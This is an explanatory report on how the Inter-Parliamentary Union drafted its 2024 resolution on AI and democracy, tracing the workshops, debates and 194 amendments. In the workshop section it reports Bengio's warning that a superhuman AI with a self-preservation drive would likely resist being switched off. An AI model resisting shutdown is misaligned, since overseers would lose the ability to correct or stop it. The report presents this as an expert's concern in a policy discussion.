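# How the Inter-Parliamentary Union drafted its 2024 resolution on AI and democracy

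## How the IPU writes a resolution, and the two members chosen to draft this one

On 17 October 2024 the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organization of national parliaments, adopted a resolution on what artificial intelligence (AI) means for democracy, human rights and the rule of law. Two members of parliament, Michelle Rempel Garner of Canada and Neema Lugangira of Tanzania, wrote the draft, and an IPU committee reworked it in Geneva in the days before it was adopted. The Canadian Group of the Inter-Parliamentary Union (2024), through which Canada's parliament takes part in the IPU, counted 25 action points in the final text. One calls on parliaments to adopt or strengthen laws and policies for the responsible creation, deployment and use of AI. The IPU had already adopted a separate resolution on autonomous weapon systems and AI in March 2024, prepared by another committee.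 That resolution appears in the IPU's *Summary Records of the Proceedings of the 148th IPU Assembly*.

### Who sits in the IPU

The IPU was founded in 1889 and is based in Geneva. It had 181 member parliaments by October 2024, and each may send a delegation of its legislators to the Assembly, which meets twice a year. Delegations often include members of several parties. Switzerland's six delegates in October 2023, for example, came from five parties (Swiss Parliament, 2023). Most member parliaments also belong to one or more of six geopolitical groups, which meet before and during each Assembly to agree positions where they can and to nominate candidates for posts. The largest in 2023 were the African group, with 52 members, and the Twelve Plus Group, with 47, including the parliaments of Canada and much of Europe. These figures come from the Parliament of Australia's *147th Assembly of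 the Inter-Parliamentary Union* (2023), its delegation's report on that meeting.

The IPU promotes representative democracy, but not all its members are democracies. China, Cuba, Iran, Russia and Viet Nam all sent delegations to the Assembly that adopted the AI resolution, so the text had to use words that they could accept or at least let pass. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, is not on the IPU's attendance lists for any of the three Assemblies at which the resolution was developed: the 147th in Luanda, Angola, in October 2023, and the 148th and 149th in Geneva in March and October 2024.

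### What a resolution obliges anyone to do

The Assembly expresses the IPU's views on political questions and recommends action, as the Canadian Group of the Inter-Parliamentary Union explained in its report on the Luanda meeting. Its resolutions do not legally bind the parliaments whose delegates adopted them or their governments.

Since 2017, the IPU has picked some parliaments from each geopolitical group every year, in rotation, to report on how they followed up its decisions (Inter-Parliamentary Union, 2023). The chosen parliaments answer a survey, and delegations can also describe their follow-up to the Assembly during a special accountability segment of the general debate.

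The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *147e Assemblée de l'UIP et réunions connexes* (2023), the official results of the Luanda meeting, gives a response rate of 71% for the 2023 survey. Of the parliaments that responded, 85% had circulated the Assembly's decisions among their members, and nearly half had taken further steps to carry out the 2022 resolutions, mostly on climate change and gender equality. About 60% of all the parliaments surveyed are therefore known to have circulated the decisions, and roughly a third are known to have done more.

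Even those further steps are hard to credit to the IPU. Guyana's case is clear enough, because its Speaker sends every IPU resolution to all members. But India put forward a bill reserving 33% of the seats in its lower house and state assemblies for women, and a list of this kind doesn't show whether an IPU text prompted a step or the parliament would have taken it anyway. Some members evidently wanted better monitoring. In July 2023, an IPU working group on the implementation of resolutions met to discuss what the Parliament of Australia described as a "more robust and comprehensive monitoring system".

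### From subject to adoption

A resolution of this type takes a year and spans three Assemblies. At the first, one of the IPU's four Standing Committees (here, the Committee on Democracy and Human Rights) chooses a subject. It debates the subject at the second and finishes the text at the third.

Parliaments propose subjects by a set deadline. The committee's Bureau, a small steering group of its members, recommends one, the committee approves it, and the Assembly confirms the choice. The Assembly also appoints the drafters, called rapporteurs. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Amendments to the IPU Statutes and Rules* (2024) gives the rules in force that year alongside changes then under discussion. Under Rule 13 of the Assembly, each subject normally has two rapporteurs, who write a "succinct, action-oriented draft resolution" and an explanatory memorandum. Other members may send them brief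 written contributions. More than two rapporteurs are possible, since the same committee's next resolution, on illegal international adoption, ended up with three.

The preparatory debate takes place before the resolution is drafted. Delegations say what they would like to see in the text, and the rapporteurs then write it.

Once the draft is out, any delegate may propose amendments in writing, no later than 15 days before the Assembly opens. For the AI resolution, the deadline was 28 September 2024 if counted from the first of the Assembly's published dates, or 29 September if counted from its formal opening the next day. The Forum of Women Parliamentarians, the IPU's body of women members, may propose amendments with a gender perspective later, until the committee closes its first sitting. The IPU's secretariat wanted to move the general deadline to 21 days before the opening, but the members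 were not due to decide on rule changes until 17 October 2024, too late to affect this text.

The committee then drafts the resolution in plenary. (For an emergency resolution that same week, the Assembly gave the drafting to a group of 11 delegations.) The timetable in the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *149th Assembly Guidebook* (2024) gave the committee a morning for debate, two three-hour sessions for drafting and an hour and a half for adoption. The official results, the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *149th IPU Assembly and related meetings* (2024), list 194 amendments from 26 parliaments, which would leave less than two minutes of drafting time per amendment. That count may be unreliable, because the IPU had published the same two totals for the committee's previous resolution, although the parliaments on the two lists differ.

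That previous resolution, on the trafficking of children into orphanages, is a fair example of how the session runs. Linda Reynolds, the Australian senator who was its co-rapporteur, explained the provisions to the committee in Luanda, and the delegations reached agreement on each amendment in turn. The committee accepted three of Canada's four amendments. It adopted the resolution by acclamation, meaning by general assent without a counted vote, and the Assembly then adopted it by consensus. India and Iran each entered a reservation on a single passage afterward. Because a delegation can let a text pass and still record an objection to part of it, adoption by acclamation doesn't show that every delegation agreed with the whole text.

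The AI resolution went through the same steps on these dates:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Committee approves the subject and the two co-rapporteurs | 26 October 2023 |
| Assembly confirms both | 27 October 2023 |
| Preparatory debate | 148th Assembly, 23–27 March 2024 |
| Co-rapporteurs' explanatory memorandum | 25 July 2024 |
| Deadline for written amendments | 28 or 29 September 2024 |
| Committee debates and redrafts the text | 14–15 October 2024 |
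| Committee adopts it | 16 October 2024 |
| Assembly adopts it | 17 October 2024 |

### The decision in Luanda

Two proposals for the committee's next subject arrived before the deadline, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union. Morocco submitted one, and Canada and Tanzania jointly submitted the other, on AI. The Bureau considered both on the morning of 26 October 2023 and recommended the joint proposal. The committee approved it, along with the nomination of Rempel Garner and Lugangira as co-rapporteurs. The Assembly confirmed the subject and the drafters at its closing sitting the next day.

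In its account of the committee's meeting, the IPU does not explain what Morocco had proposed or why the Bureau preferred AI. The committee's president, Asiskumar Gajadien of Suriname, remarked that the new subject suited the areas the committee had chosen to work on, which may be why the Bureau preferred it. One of those areas, which run to 2026, is democracy and human rights in the digital era, a close match for a proposal on AI.

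The AI proposal may also have benefited from being uncontroversial, as the IPU recorded no objection to it. Two rival proposals for an emergency debate on Israel and Gaza had gone to a roll-call vote that week, and neither won the required two-thirds majority, which the Australian delegation called a first in the IPU's history. The Swiss Parliament described an outcry and a charged atmosphere when the result came. No source connects that vote to the Bureau's choice, though, and the Bureau might well have made the same choice without the dispute.

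Rempel Garner and Lugangira (2024) described their role more modestly in their explanatory memorandum, *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy, human rights and the rule of law*. They wrote that interested delegates began a debate on AI in Luanda and that the two of them "initiated a dialogue and commenced work" there. In fact, they had brought the subject to the committee themselves, and their proposal had beaten another for the slot. Proposing the subject seems to bring a role in drafting the resolution, at least in this committee. A year later, Belgium's proposal on illegal adoption won, and a Belgian member became one of the rapporteurs.

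### The two drafters and what they wanted

Rempel Garner was one of four members of Canada's delegation in Luanda and sat on the executive committee of the Canadian Group by the time the IPU adopted the resolution. Lugangira was a member of Tanzania's National Assembly, whose Speaker, Tulia Ackson, was elected IPU president on the day the Assembly confirmed the two drafters. Nothing in the record links Ackson's election to Lugangira's appointment. At the next Assembly, Ackson opened a workshop on AI by telling members that they would have to build a regulatory framework "almost from scratch".

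The report by the Canadian Group of the Inter-Parliamentary Union records Rempel Garner's case for the subject. She argued that AI was moving fast and that members of parliament had to understand it properly before they could contribute anything useful to policy. She said people were already using AI to exploit women and children, and that it could badly disrupt elections and other democratic processes. She thought the IPU's mandate made it the best place to start a debate from a parliamentary angle and to set out in a resolution what members of parliament should do.

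That argument includes little about the opportunities of AI. Rempel Garner gave them more emphasis a year later, after the adoption, when she told the Canadian Group of the Inter-Parliamentary Union that members from around the world shared concerns about AI but also wanted to learn about the opportunities. She also spoke of maximizing the benefits "while mitigating risks to humanity". Her emphasis may have changed partly because of the year of hearings and debate in between, or simply because of the occasion.

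According to the memorandum, Rempel Garner and Lugangira both wanted to narrow the gap between the pace of the technology and the pace of legislative oversight, a gap they dated from the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. They worried about the most vulnerable citizens, including people whom the benefits of AI do not reach, and thought existing democratic institutions were vulnerable too. As a remedy, they looked to new legal frameworks and better use of those that countries already have.

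Besides giving advice on regulating AI, the drafters wanted their resolution to claim a place for legislators in negotiations that governments usually keep to themselves. In March 2024, they sent written comments on the IPU's behalf to the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. They argued that parliaments connect what states agree internationally with what happens in people's lives, but that governments too often negotiate without properly consulting them, and the agreements then go unimplemented. As one would expect from an organization of parliaments, they asked the UN body to insist on a role for parliaments at every level.

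In their accounts of the Luanda decision, neither the IPU nor the Canadian Group said why a Canadian and a Tanzanian were paired. This committee normally has drafters from different regions. It had an Australian and a Peruvian for the orphanage resolution, and an Argentine, a Belgian and an Indian for the one on adoption. The two may have been paired because a text with sponsors in both the Twelve Plus and African groups would start with more support, but this is a guess.

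By December 2023 the two members had decided to hold a series of online workshops with outside experts before the preparatory debate, and to lead them themselves.

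## What experts and delegations argued before the amendments, and the first draft

### Three online workshops

The workshops ran from January to March 2024 and were open to parliamentary staff as well as members. The IPU's *Parliaments and AI* (2023), which announced the series, presented it as both training and preparation for the resolution. According to the IPU's *Summary Records of the Proceedings*, Lugangira later told the committee that 204, 101 and 147 parliamentarians had attended, from 110 national parliaments, or about 60% of the IPU's membership.

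| Date | Subject | Speakers | Parliamentarians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January | Recent advances in AI | Yoshua Bengio, Inma Martinez | 204 |
| 15 February | Impacts on society | Tawfik Jelassi, Joel Blit, Philip Thigo | 101 |
| 6 March | Global responses | Carol Roach, Martin Ulbrich, Quintin Chou-Lambert | 147 |

Denis Naughten, an Irish member of parliament who chaired the IPU's working group on science and technology, moderated the third session and later published extracts from all three as podcasts. His *Special AI edition* covers the first session, where Bengio, founder of the Montreal AI institute Mila, gave the gravest talk.

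Bengio began by explaining that developers train AI systems on ever more text, images and video. The systems extract information from this data in a form that people can't easily inspect, so nobody knows exactly what they have learned. Developers had kept making progress by adding data and computing power while using much the same methods. Bengio thought that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as competent as humans at practically every intellectual task, could arrive in a few years or a couple of decades.

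He argued that AI could be dangerous because how good a system is at reaching goals is separate from which goals it has. A more capable system can therefore do more harm as well as more good, depending on who sets the goal. He said the systems of January 2024 had no strong drive to keep themselves running, but somebody could give them one, or it could emerge as a side effect of other goals. A superhuman AI with such a drive would most likely resist being turned off.

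Bengio had three recommendations for governments, which he had also made to the US Senate:

- National rules and international treaties should keep unsafe systems from being built or deployed, with companies carrying the burden of showing that a system is safe.
- Governments should invest massively in research on how to build AI that people can control. He didn't think stopping was an option, because other countries would carry on if one stopped, and the United States would not stop, if only for military reasons.
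- Governments should prepare for people who will try to build dangerous systems whatever the laws say.

Martinez, who chaired an expert group at the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, was more willing to talk about stopping. She said that people have every right to press the stop button, but that it is more useful to demand that each new system solve a real problem. In her view, AI is a tool, not an entity, and people keep control by making sure they can audit it and switch it off. That doesn't really answer Bengio's worry that a sufficiently capable system might prevent them from doing so. Martinez saw the loss of public trust as probably the biggest threat to democracy and blamed social media platforms for spreading false content. She also wanted the Global South, the drafters' term for developing countries, involved in building AI, because systems trained on unrepresentative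 data treat people unequally.

The second session was about economics and power. *IPU – Workshop for parliamentarians on AI 2/3*, a Dutch Senate memo, summarizes a talk by Blit, an economist at the University of Waterloo in Canada. He compared AI with steam and electricity, whose full effects took decades to appear. A new technology first replaces an old one within existing processes, then forces whole industries to reorganize, and finally combines with other technologies into something new. Blit placed AI in the first phase, when the effects on jobs are fairly predictable, but close to the second, when they become harder to predict. That makes it hard to write rules in advance. Thigo, an adviser to Kenya's government, said that Western companies dominate AI in Africa and Latin America because they have the infrastructure, data, talent and computing power. He wanted regulation built around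 human dignity and climate protection.

At the third session, an audience member asked how legislators could make their laws future-proof. According to the Eerste Kamer's memo on the session, Ulbrich, a European Commission official who presented the EU's AI Act, answered that they can't, because nobody can regulate a technology that doesn't exist yet. He expected the AI Act itself to be out of date within a few years. But he added that data protection and anti-discrimination law already apply to new technology. On deepfakes (AI-generated images or recordings that falsely show real people), he said that either measures such as watermarks will preserve some trust in what people see, or personal contact will become the norm again.

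Chou-Lambert, from the office of the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy, presented the work of the UN advisory body on AI, of which Thigo was a member. The body had published an interim report in December 2023, and the drafters, Rempel Garner and Lugangira, responded the following March with written comments demanding a role for parliaments. They called parliaments "enablers of AI governance" because parliaments pass laws and oversee the governments that carry them out.

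### The experts at the March debate

The preparatory debate took place in Geneva on the morning of 25 March 2024 and lasted two hours and 40 minutes. Two guest experts spoke, as did 30 national delegations and the Arab Parliament, an associate member of the IPU. Rempel Garner opened by saying that the draft had to be based on consensus and that the Global South needed a stronger voice.

Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU), said countries were unevenly prepared for AI. In an ITU survey, about 60% of the countries that responded had no AI strategy and 83% had no AI regulations. Some 2.6 billion people were still offline, and a handful of countries produced nearly half of the publications and patents on AI. He didn't think anyone could stop AI's development, and he advised reducing the risks and spreading the benefits.

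Prateek Sibal of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, gave the delegations a menu of seven ways to regulate AI:

| Approach | How it works | Sibal's example |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | States principles, with no obligations or enforcement | UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics |
| Standards | Leaves the detail to technical standards | Standards required under the EU AI Act |
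| Agile rules | Lets regulators and companies try out AI under supervision | Regulatory sandboxes |
| Adaptation | Applies or amends existing laws | Rules for health, education, finance and justice |
| Risk | Sets stricter duties for riskier uses | EU AI Act; bills in Brazil, Chile and Colombia |
| Rights | Starts from the people a system could harm and the rights at stake | A proposal by the researcher Margaret Mitchell |
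| Command and control | Imposes obligations and penalties | California's rules on deepfakes |

Sibal said that no single approach was correct and that parliaments could combine them. But the risk-based and rights-based approaches are hard to combine. A risk-based law allows some danger to rights where lawmakers judge it to be small, while under the rights-based approach, as Sibal described it, human rights are indivisible and nobody should weigh them against risks.

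After the debate, Gutiérrez (2024) expanded the list of approaches to nine in a consultation paper for UNESCO, adding measures that build skills and infrastructure and rules that require transparency. The final version (Gutiérrez, 2026), in *Governing AI*, acknowledges the March Assembly and the three workshops.

### What the delegations wanted

Nearly every delegation listed AI's benefits and dangers, and many described their own national strategies at length. Their demands differed mainly on how strict the rules should be, who should write them and what developing countries should get.

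Some delegations wanted binding rules to protect rights. Türkiye's delegate, who has a disability, said that AI had made her life more accessible, and asked for binding regulation with sanctions and a strict international mechanism to control the technology. The Arab Parliament had produced a model law in 2022 with penalties for violating human rights. It wanted the resolution to urge parliaments to legislate and to set up their own AI committees, and it favored an international convention. Cyprus called for a comprehensive regulatory framework and praised the EU AI Act both for its requirements on transparency, accountability and human oversight and for encouraging innovation and competitiveness. Bahrain's delegate, citing the UN Human Rights Council, said that countries should stop selling and using AI that can identify faces and predict behavior until proper rules exist.

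Kenya and China both spoke about fairness between countries, but Kenya was concerned with representation and China with access. African knowledge and beliefs have often been passed on by word of mouth, so they are missing from the internet, where developers collect their data. Kenya's delegate, J.K. Waweru, asked whether languages and religions that are absent online would die out. Kenya wanted affirmative action to correct the imbalance, and Waweru invited investors to build data centers there. China argued that every country has a right to develop and use AI. It supported sharing knowledge and open-source technology, and opposed "exclusive blocs", technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures. By coercive measures it probably meant US export controls on advanced chips, although the delegate named no country. China also wanted a universally recognized framework for governing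 AI, provided that it respected each country's own rules.

Iran's delegate was more direct, saying that laws passed in some states should not become models for others and that each state should legislate from its own experience and context. Sibal had made a milder version of this point, warning that a measure that works in one country may not work in another. But Iran also asked for technology transfer and international cooperation, and some developing countries wanted the outside help with lawmaking that Iran distrusted. Malaysia hoped that UNESCO and other organizations would supply frameworks to help developing countries legislate. Bangladesh asked the ITU, UNESCO and the committee itself for help in writing a national AI law.

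Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia all favored an agile approach, but evidently meant different things by it. Japan wanted agile international governance and asked that the resolution consider all regulatory approaches. It also asked for attention to education, because technical and institutional measures alone would not stop disinformation. The Emirates, which had appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and tested projects in sandboxes, favored an agile international agreement drawn up with companies and civil society. Saudi Arabia combined agile regulation with a strict framework for privacy, and wanted governments, not private companies, to oversee AI agencies.

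The co-rapporteurs closed the debate with summaries. Rempel Garner mentioned the risk of a few multinational corporations determining government policy and praised Waweru's remarks on oral traditions. Lugangira hoped for proposals for a global AI standard. She also overstated the number of countries that had developed AI regulations, putting it at over 100. Lamanauskas had said that some 100 countries were still developing regulations and policies, and Sibal had counted 31 that had passed any law referring to AI between 2016 and 2022.

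### How extreme risk came up

Before the debate, the IPU's background note of 8 March, *Debate preparatorio sobre la Resolución El impacto de la inteligencia artificial* (2024, in Spanish translation), listed the risks that experts had identified and called events that could lead to human extinction the most worrying. In a message at the opening of the Assembly, the day before the debate, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, named unregulated AI as an existential threat alongside pandemics and nuclear weapons (IPU, *Results of the proceedings*, 2024).

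Lamanauskas said that people increasingly saw AI as an existential threat but that the reality was more complex, and he moved on to disinformation, deepfakes and bias. Only a few delegations returned to that threat. To show that the discussion was urgent, Indonesia cited the statement by the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its requests, however, were about ethics, autonomous weapons and technology transfer. The United Arab Emirates wanted mechanisms to prevent AI from overtaking human intelligence but didn't describe any. The request was surprising from a government so keen on AI, and it would be far harder to put into law than a regulatory sandbox.

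Morocco's delegate asked whether people simply feared the unknown or had good reason to worry that AI would exceed human intelligence. She concluded that misinformation was the greatest threat for the moment. Benin warned of an "algocracy", in which companies and states hand decisions to machines and humans lose control of how AI develops. Rempel Garner took up Benin's version of the worry in her summing-up. Neither she nor Lugangira mentioned extinction.

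Nobody in the debate offered anything as specific as Bengio's three recommendations. The delegations that raised extreme risk suggested very little that the drafters could turn into an action for parliaments.

### The workshop that afternoon

A separate workshop later that day was meant to be more practical. Lugangira opened it by inviting members to join a new IPU caucus on AI, with a group chat to keep discussion going until October. She described how deepfakes sexualize women in politics, and wanted globally accepted minimum standards because AI crosses borders. Rempel Garner spoke about provenance tools, which let people check where an image came from and whether AI has altered it. She said many AI companies vehemently opposed having a standards body set an ethical framework, and that parliamentarians should make the rules instead of adopting rules made by others.

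Speakers had told parliaments to consult their scientists, but Tonga's delegate pointed out that small island states don't have enough of them. Naughten replied that his working group and the ITU were preparing a list of resources. Another delegate complained that the workshop had not produced the specific solutions she had expected, such as regulations that parliaments could put in place. Naughten told her that the resolution would provide guidance.

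Jerry Buttimer of Ireland distrusted laws based only on principles, because that approach had failed in the 2008 financial crisis. Sibal warned that laws about particular techniques, such as watermarks, could quickly become outdated. To address both concerns, the drafters' guidance would have to impose real obligations without tying them to today's technology.

The drafters asked for written comments by mid-April and promised a draft by about July. In their memorandum, Rempel Garner and Lugangira list election interference among the workshop's main takeaways, along with the need for digital literacy and for policy that isn't dictated by a few northern corporations. The workshop's summary record doesn't mention election interference. Delegates had discussed it at an earlier meeting that morning, so the memorandum seems to combine the two meetings.

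### The draft of 25 July 2024

The text that Rempel Garner and Lugangira submitted on 25 July fits on two pages. It has ten preambular paragraphs, which set out facts and concerns, and nine operative paragraphs, which request action. In the operative part, the drafters asked for:

1. more international cooperation to maximize the benefits of AI while preventing risk;
2. the inclusion of every region, including the Global South, in debates on standards;
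3. strong national legal frameworks, written quickly, and a contribution by parliaments to global ones;
4. an urgent review of existing laws for loopholes that AI has opened;
5. legislation against deepfake intimate images and against AI-generated content that spreads hate speech or incites violence;
6. tools that help people determine where online images and content come from;
7. high priority for AI in parliamentary debate, and policies that keep pace with the technology;
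8. continuing education about AI, including for parliamentarians;
9. continued attention to responsible AI from parliaments and the IPU.

Much of this comes directly from the hearings. The review of existing laws matches what Ulbrich and Sibal had said, and Lugangira had asked for one in the afternoon workshop. The provenance tools were Rempel Garner's own theme. The preamble says that AI may disproportionately affect women and girls, and the fifth request deals with the abuse that both drafters had described. The preamble also accuses big technology companies of lobbying for rules that may primarily benefit themselves.

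The draft accommodates several positions on the questions that divided the delegations. It includes the "strong legal frameworks" that Türkiye and the Arab Parliament wanted, but no sanctions and no convention. The preamble makes room for innovation, as Japan and the Emirates would have wanted, and recognizes that countries may be able to adapt their existing laws, which Iran could accept. The drafters did not favor any of Sibal's seven approaches. Kenya and China got a reference to including the Global South in debates, but nothing on missing data, technology transfer or access to computing power.

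The draft's largest omission is elections, which had been part of Rempel Garner's case for the subject in Luanda. Germany's delegate had also pointed out that more than 60 countries would hold parliamentary elections in 2024. The draft doesn't mention disinformation either, though the provenance tools would help with both. Privacy, surveillance, biased algorithms and jobs are missing too, although they came up repeatedly in March. The draft also leaves out autonomous weapons, which the IPU had covered in its separate resolution.

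The draft also drops extreme risk, unless "preventing risk" in the first request covers it. It contains nothing like Bengio's proposals that companies prove their systems safe and that governments pay for research on controlling AI. Rempel Garner and Lugangira don't explain these omissions in their memorandum. They may have kept to what every delegation could support, or to the IPU's rule that drafts be succinct, and left the rest to amendments.

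The draft contains somewhat less than the drafters promised in the memorandum. They wrote that the resolution underlines how AI affects some of the most vulnerable citizens, but women and girls are the only vulnerable group the draft names. And despite their complaint to the UN advisory body, no paragraph asks governments to consult parliaments before they negotiate.

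## The 194 amendments: where parliaments disagreed and whose wording survived

By the deadline in late September 2024, 26 parliaments had proposed amendments to Rempel Garner and Lugangira's 19-paragraph draft. The IPU issued them on 10 October in a single document with 194 entries, matching the IPU's total. The Forum of Women Parliamentarians proposed three more, according to the IPU. The text that Rempel Garner and Lugangira brought back to the committee on 16 October has 40 paragraphs, 15 preambular and 25 operative.

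The draft doubled in length because the committee added a lot and removed almost nothing. All 19 paragraphs of the July draft are recognizable in the October text. Parliaments made eight proposals to delete or replace a whole paragraph, but none of those paragraphs disappeared. China, for example, wanted to replace the opening paragraph with a reference to international law, the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The committee put China's paragraph first and kept the old one, somewhat expanded, as the second.

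Five parliaments submitted nearly half of the amendments: Thailand (22), France (20), South Africa (18), Sweden (16) and Nicaragua (15). Submitting many amendments didn't help much. Thailand got one whole paragraph and a few phrases into the text, while Romania, with 13 amendments, supplied the basis of six paragraphs. China submitted only two, and both were accepted with small changes. Kenya, Türkiye and Japan, which had made demands in March, submitted none. Kenya's concern about languages missing from the internet still got into the text through a South African paragraph on multilingual training data.

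The table lists the 25 operative paragraphs and the earlier wording closest to each. Matching words show where a phrase probably came from, but not why the committee took it.

| No. | Request | Closest earlier wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More international cooperation, including to reduce technological gaps | July draft; Sweden, South Africa |
| 2 | Urgent measures on digital infrastructure, connectivity and skills | Romania |
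| 3 | Equal participation of all countries in debates on standards | July draft; Azerbaijan, Nicaragua, India |
| 4 | Strong legal frameworks for AI | July draft; Switzerland |
| 5 | Transparency, accountability and recourse for victims in those frameworks | France |
| 6 | Review of existing laws for loopholes | July draft; Nicaragua, Sweden, South Africa |
| 7 | Action against gender-based violence that AI generates or facilitates | Probably the Women's Forum |
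| 8 | Access for girls and women to science and technology | Romania |
| 9 | No discrimination from biased data and algorithms | France |
| 10 | Laws against deepfake intimate images, hate speech and incitement | July draft; Germany |
| 11 | Tools to verify AI-generated images; data privacy | July draft; India |
| 12 | Linguistic and cultural diversity | South Africa |
| 13 | High priority for AI in parliamentary debate | July draft; China |
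| 14 | Training, specialized bodies and exchanges for parliaments | Romania, Thailand |
| 15 | Strategies for the labor market | Bahrain, Sweden |
| 16 | Public awareness of AI's effects | South Sudan |
| 17 | Education on the uses and risks of AI | July draft; France, Sweden |
| 18 | Action against political surveillance and other privacy violations | Thailand |
| 19 | Opposition to separating data sets and models by country | Germany |
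| 20 | Independent research | Sweden |
| 21 | Research on health, education and climate change | Bahrain |
| 22 | Disclosure by companies of data use and decision-making | Bahrain |
| 23 | Cybersecurity standards for AI | Bahrain |
| 24 | Parliamentary input to international AI processes | Romania |
| 25 | Continued attention to responsible AI | July draft; South Africa, India |

Paragraph 24 partly adds the international role for parliaments that was missing from the July draft. The IPU (2024) later summarized the resolution in four key demands, on risks to women and girls, deepfakes, tools for checking images, and the review of existing laws. All four subjects were already in the July draft.

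### One paragraph, word by word

The third request in Rempel Garner and Lugangira's July draft, on strong legal frameworks, became paragraph 4. Eight parliaments wanted to change it.

| July draft | Proposed instead | October text |
|---|---|---|
| "quickly develop" | Switzerland: "adopt or maintain"; India: "show urgency in developing"; Azerbaijan: respond "effectively by developing" | "effectively and transparently adopt or maintain" |
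| "strong legal frameworks and policies" | Thailand: "sound national legal and regulatory frameworks" | Unchanged |
| "creation, deployment and use" | India: "development" for "creation"; Nicaragua: "transfer" for "deployment" | Unchanged |
| "AI technology" | Switzerland: "AI systems" | Unchanged |
| "contribute to efforts to set global standards and frameworks" | Switzerland: coordinate with existing efforts; Russia: "fair international technical standards" | "contribute to efforts to establish global standards and frameworks" |
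| "for the same goal" | Nicaragua: add a list of principles, such as transparency and data protection | Deleted |

In the final version of Rempel Garner and Lugangira's text, the Assembly changed only the grammar of this paragraph.

"Adopt or maintain" is weaker than "quickly develop", because a parliament that already has a law can comply by keeping it. Few parliaments could do this in 2024, since most of the countries in the ITU's survey had no AI regulations to keep, so the loss of "quickly" matters more. A news release on the website of David McGuinty, a Canadian member of parliament, gives the phrase as "adopt or strengthen", which is stronger than the resolution's wording.

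The committee softened other wording too. In July the drafters were "alarmed" that AI had already had considerable impacts on democracy, human rights and the rule of law. India proposed "noting" instead, and the committee agreed. France and Romania wanted to call the impacts negative or adverse, but the October text has only "impacts". Parliaments are now asked to "give priority" to reviewing their laws rather than to review them "urgently", and "preventing risk" became "mitigating risks". The word "urgent" now applies only to digital infrastructure, connectivity and skills.

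### Sovereignty or common rules

Nicaragua pressed hardest for national control. It wanted to replace the draft's concern about missing AI laws with a statement that each parliament needs to legislate while respecting state sovereignty. It also wanted the review of existing laws to protect state sovereignty and self-determination. Germany, by contrast, proposed that parliaments work toward "a globally agreed upon and consolidated regulatory framework", building on what different regions already do.

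Both countries influenced the final text. The preamble now says that any initiative to regulate AI should recognize national sovereignty, and paragraph 6 lists state sovereignty beside democracy, human rights and the rule of law. The preamble also regrets the lack of a "globally agreed upon framework". The operative part omits Germany's request to work toward one, although paragraph 4 asks parliaments to contribute to global standards. Nicaragua gained more than Germany, since its sovereignty principle would also apply to a global framework.

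Four European parliaments wanted the resolution to name the Council of Europe's May 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. France and Romania welcomed it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Lithuania pointed out that any state can join and thought it could become the global standard. Germany proposed replacing the entire request to review existing laws with a reference to the convention. The final text doesn't name the convention, but it does use the phrase "adopt or maintain", which also appears in the convention as Germany quoted it.

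The committee left out nearly every instrument that anyone proposed to name, so omitting the convention was not necessarily a defeat for Europe. Romania had proposed a reference to the UN's Global Digital Compact, and the committee kept the description of the Compact but replaced its name with "ongoing initiatives". The final text also omits two UN General Assembly resolutions on AI and the IPU's own March resolution on autonomous weapons, which Austria had wanted to recall. Only the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration remain. An endorsement might have helped the convention's supporters, since the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE) was still urging member states to sign it in *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (2026).

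The delegations also differed on how plainly to describe abuse by governments. Sweden twice proposed a reference to totalitarian states or regimes, and France proposed a warning about AI as a means of repression. The final text includes neither. It does include Thailand's paragraph against political surveillance and biometric categorization, almost unchanged, even though the IPU's members include China, Iran and Russia. The paragraph covers only "unacceptable" practices and "unwarranted" surveillance, so any government can maintain that its own surveillance is acceptable and warranted.

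### The criticism of technology companies

India wanted to replace the July draft's accusation of self-serving lobbying with a call for technology companies to work together on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. South Korea wanted to limit the accusation to "certain" companies. Nicaragua wanted to single out arms companies, and the Philippines wanted to add the effects on labor.

The committee made the accusation harsher instead, and the paragraph grew from 22 words to 73. It added Germany's charge that companies want control over training data and thus over AI's future development, and Thailand's list of misdeeds, including the manipulation of personal data, unethical marketing and biased algorithms. The combined sentence is clumsy because it reads as if companies lobbied by means of biased algorithms.

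The July draft had no request aimed at companies. Bahrain's paragraph 22 now calls for standards that require companies to disclose how they use data and how their AI applications reach decisions. France's paragraph 5 calls for accountability from private as well as public users of AI. These two paragraphs are more useful to legislators than the longer accusation.

### Who is harmed

Ten parliaments submitted amendments to the draft's statement that AI may disproportionately affect women and girls. Argentina wanted "vulnerable individuals" instead. India and Nicaragua wanted to mention women as one vulnerable group among others, and Thailand wanted to add the elderly and people with disabilities. The Philippines proposed including non-binary people. Germany wanted to say that AI can discriminate if its underlying data are discriminatory. That wording is more precise about the cause but leaves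 out deliberate abuse. Russia's amendment was apparently a deletion. The committee settled on wording that names children, women and girls, and disabled persons.

The October text refers to women or gender in eight of its 40 paragraphs, up from one of 19 in July. Romania contributed three of the eight paragraphs: a warning that AI can amplify gender inequality, a request on digital infrastructure that includes removing "digital gender barriers", and a request on women's education and careers. Germany added that most deepfake intimate images are pornographic and disproportionately target women and girls.

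Much of the rest probably came from the Women's Forum, which debated the draft on 13 October with 108 parliamentarians, 99 of them women. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) reports that the debate produced three amendments and four statements of support for national amendments, and that the committee integrated most of the Forum's proposals, but it doesn't give their wording. Two paragraphs of the resolution closely match the IPU's account of the debate and nothing in the national amendments. One is the preambular paragraph on deepfakes that silence women in politics and exclude them from public life. The other is operative paragraph 7, on gender-based violence, which requests better content moderation, effective reporting mechanisms and procedures to remove illegal content. The third amendment may be the new mention of violence against women in politics elsewhere in the preamble, but that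 match is weaker.

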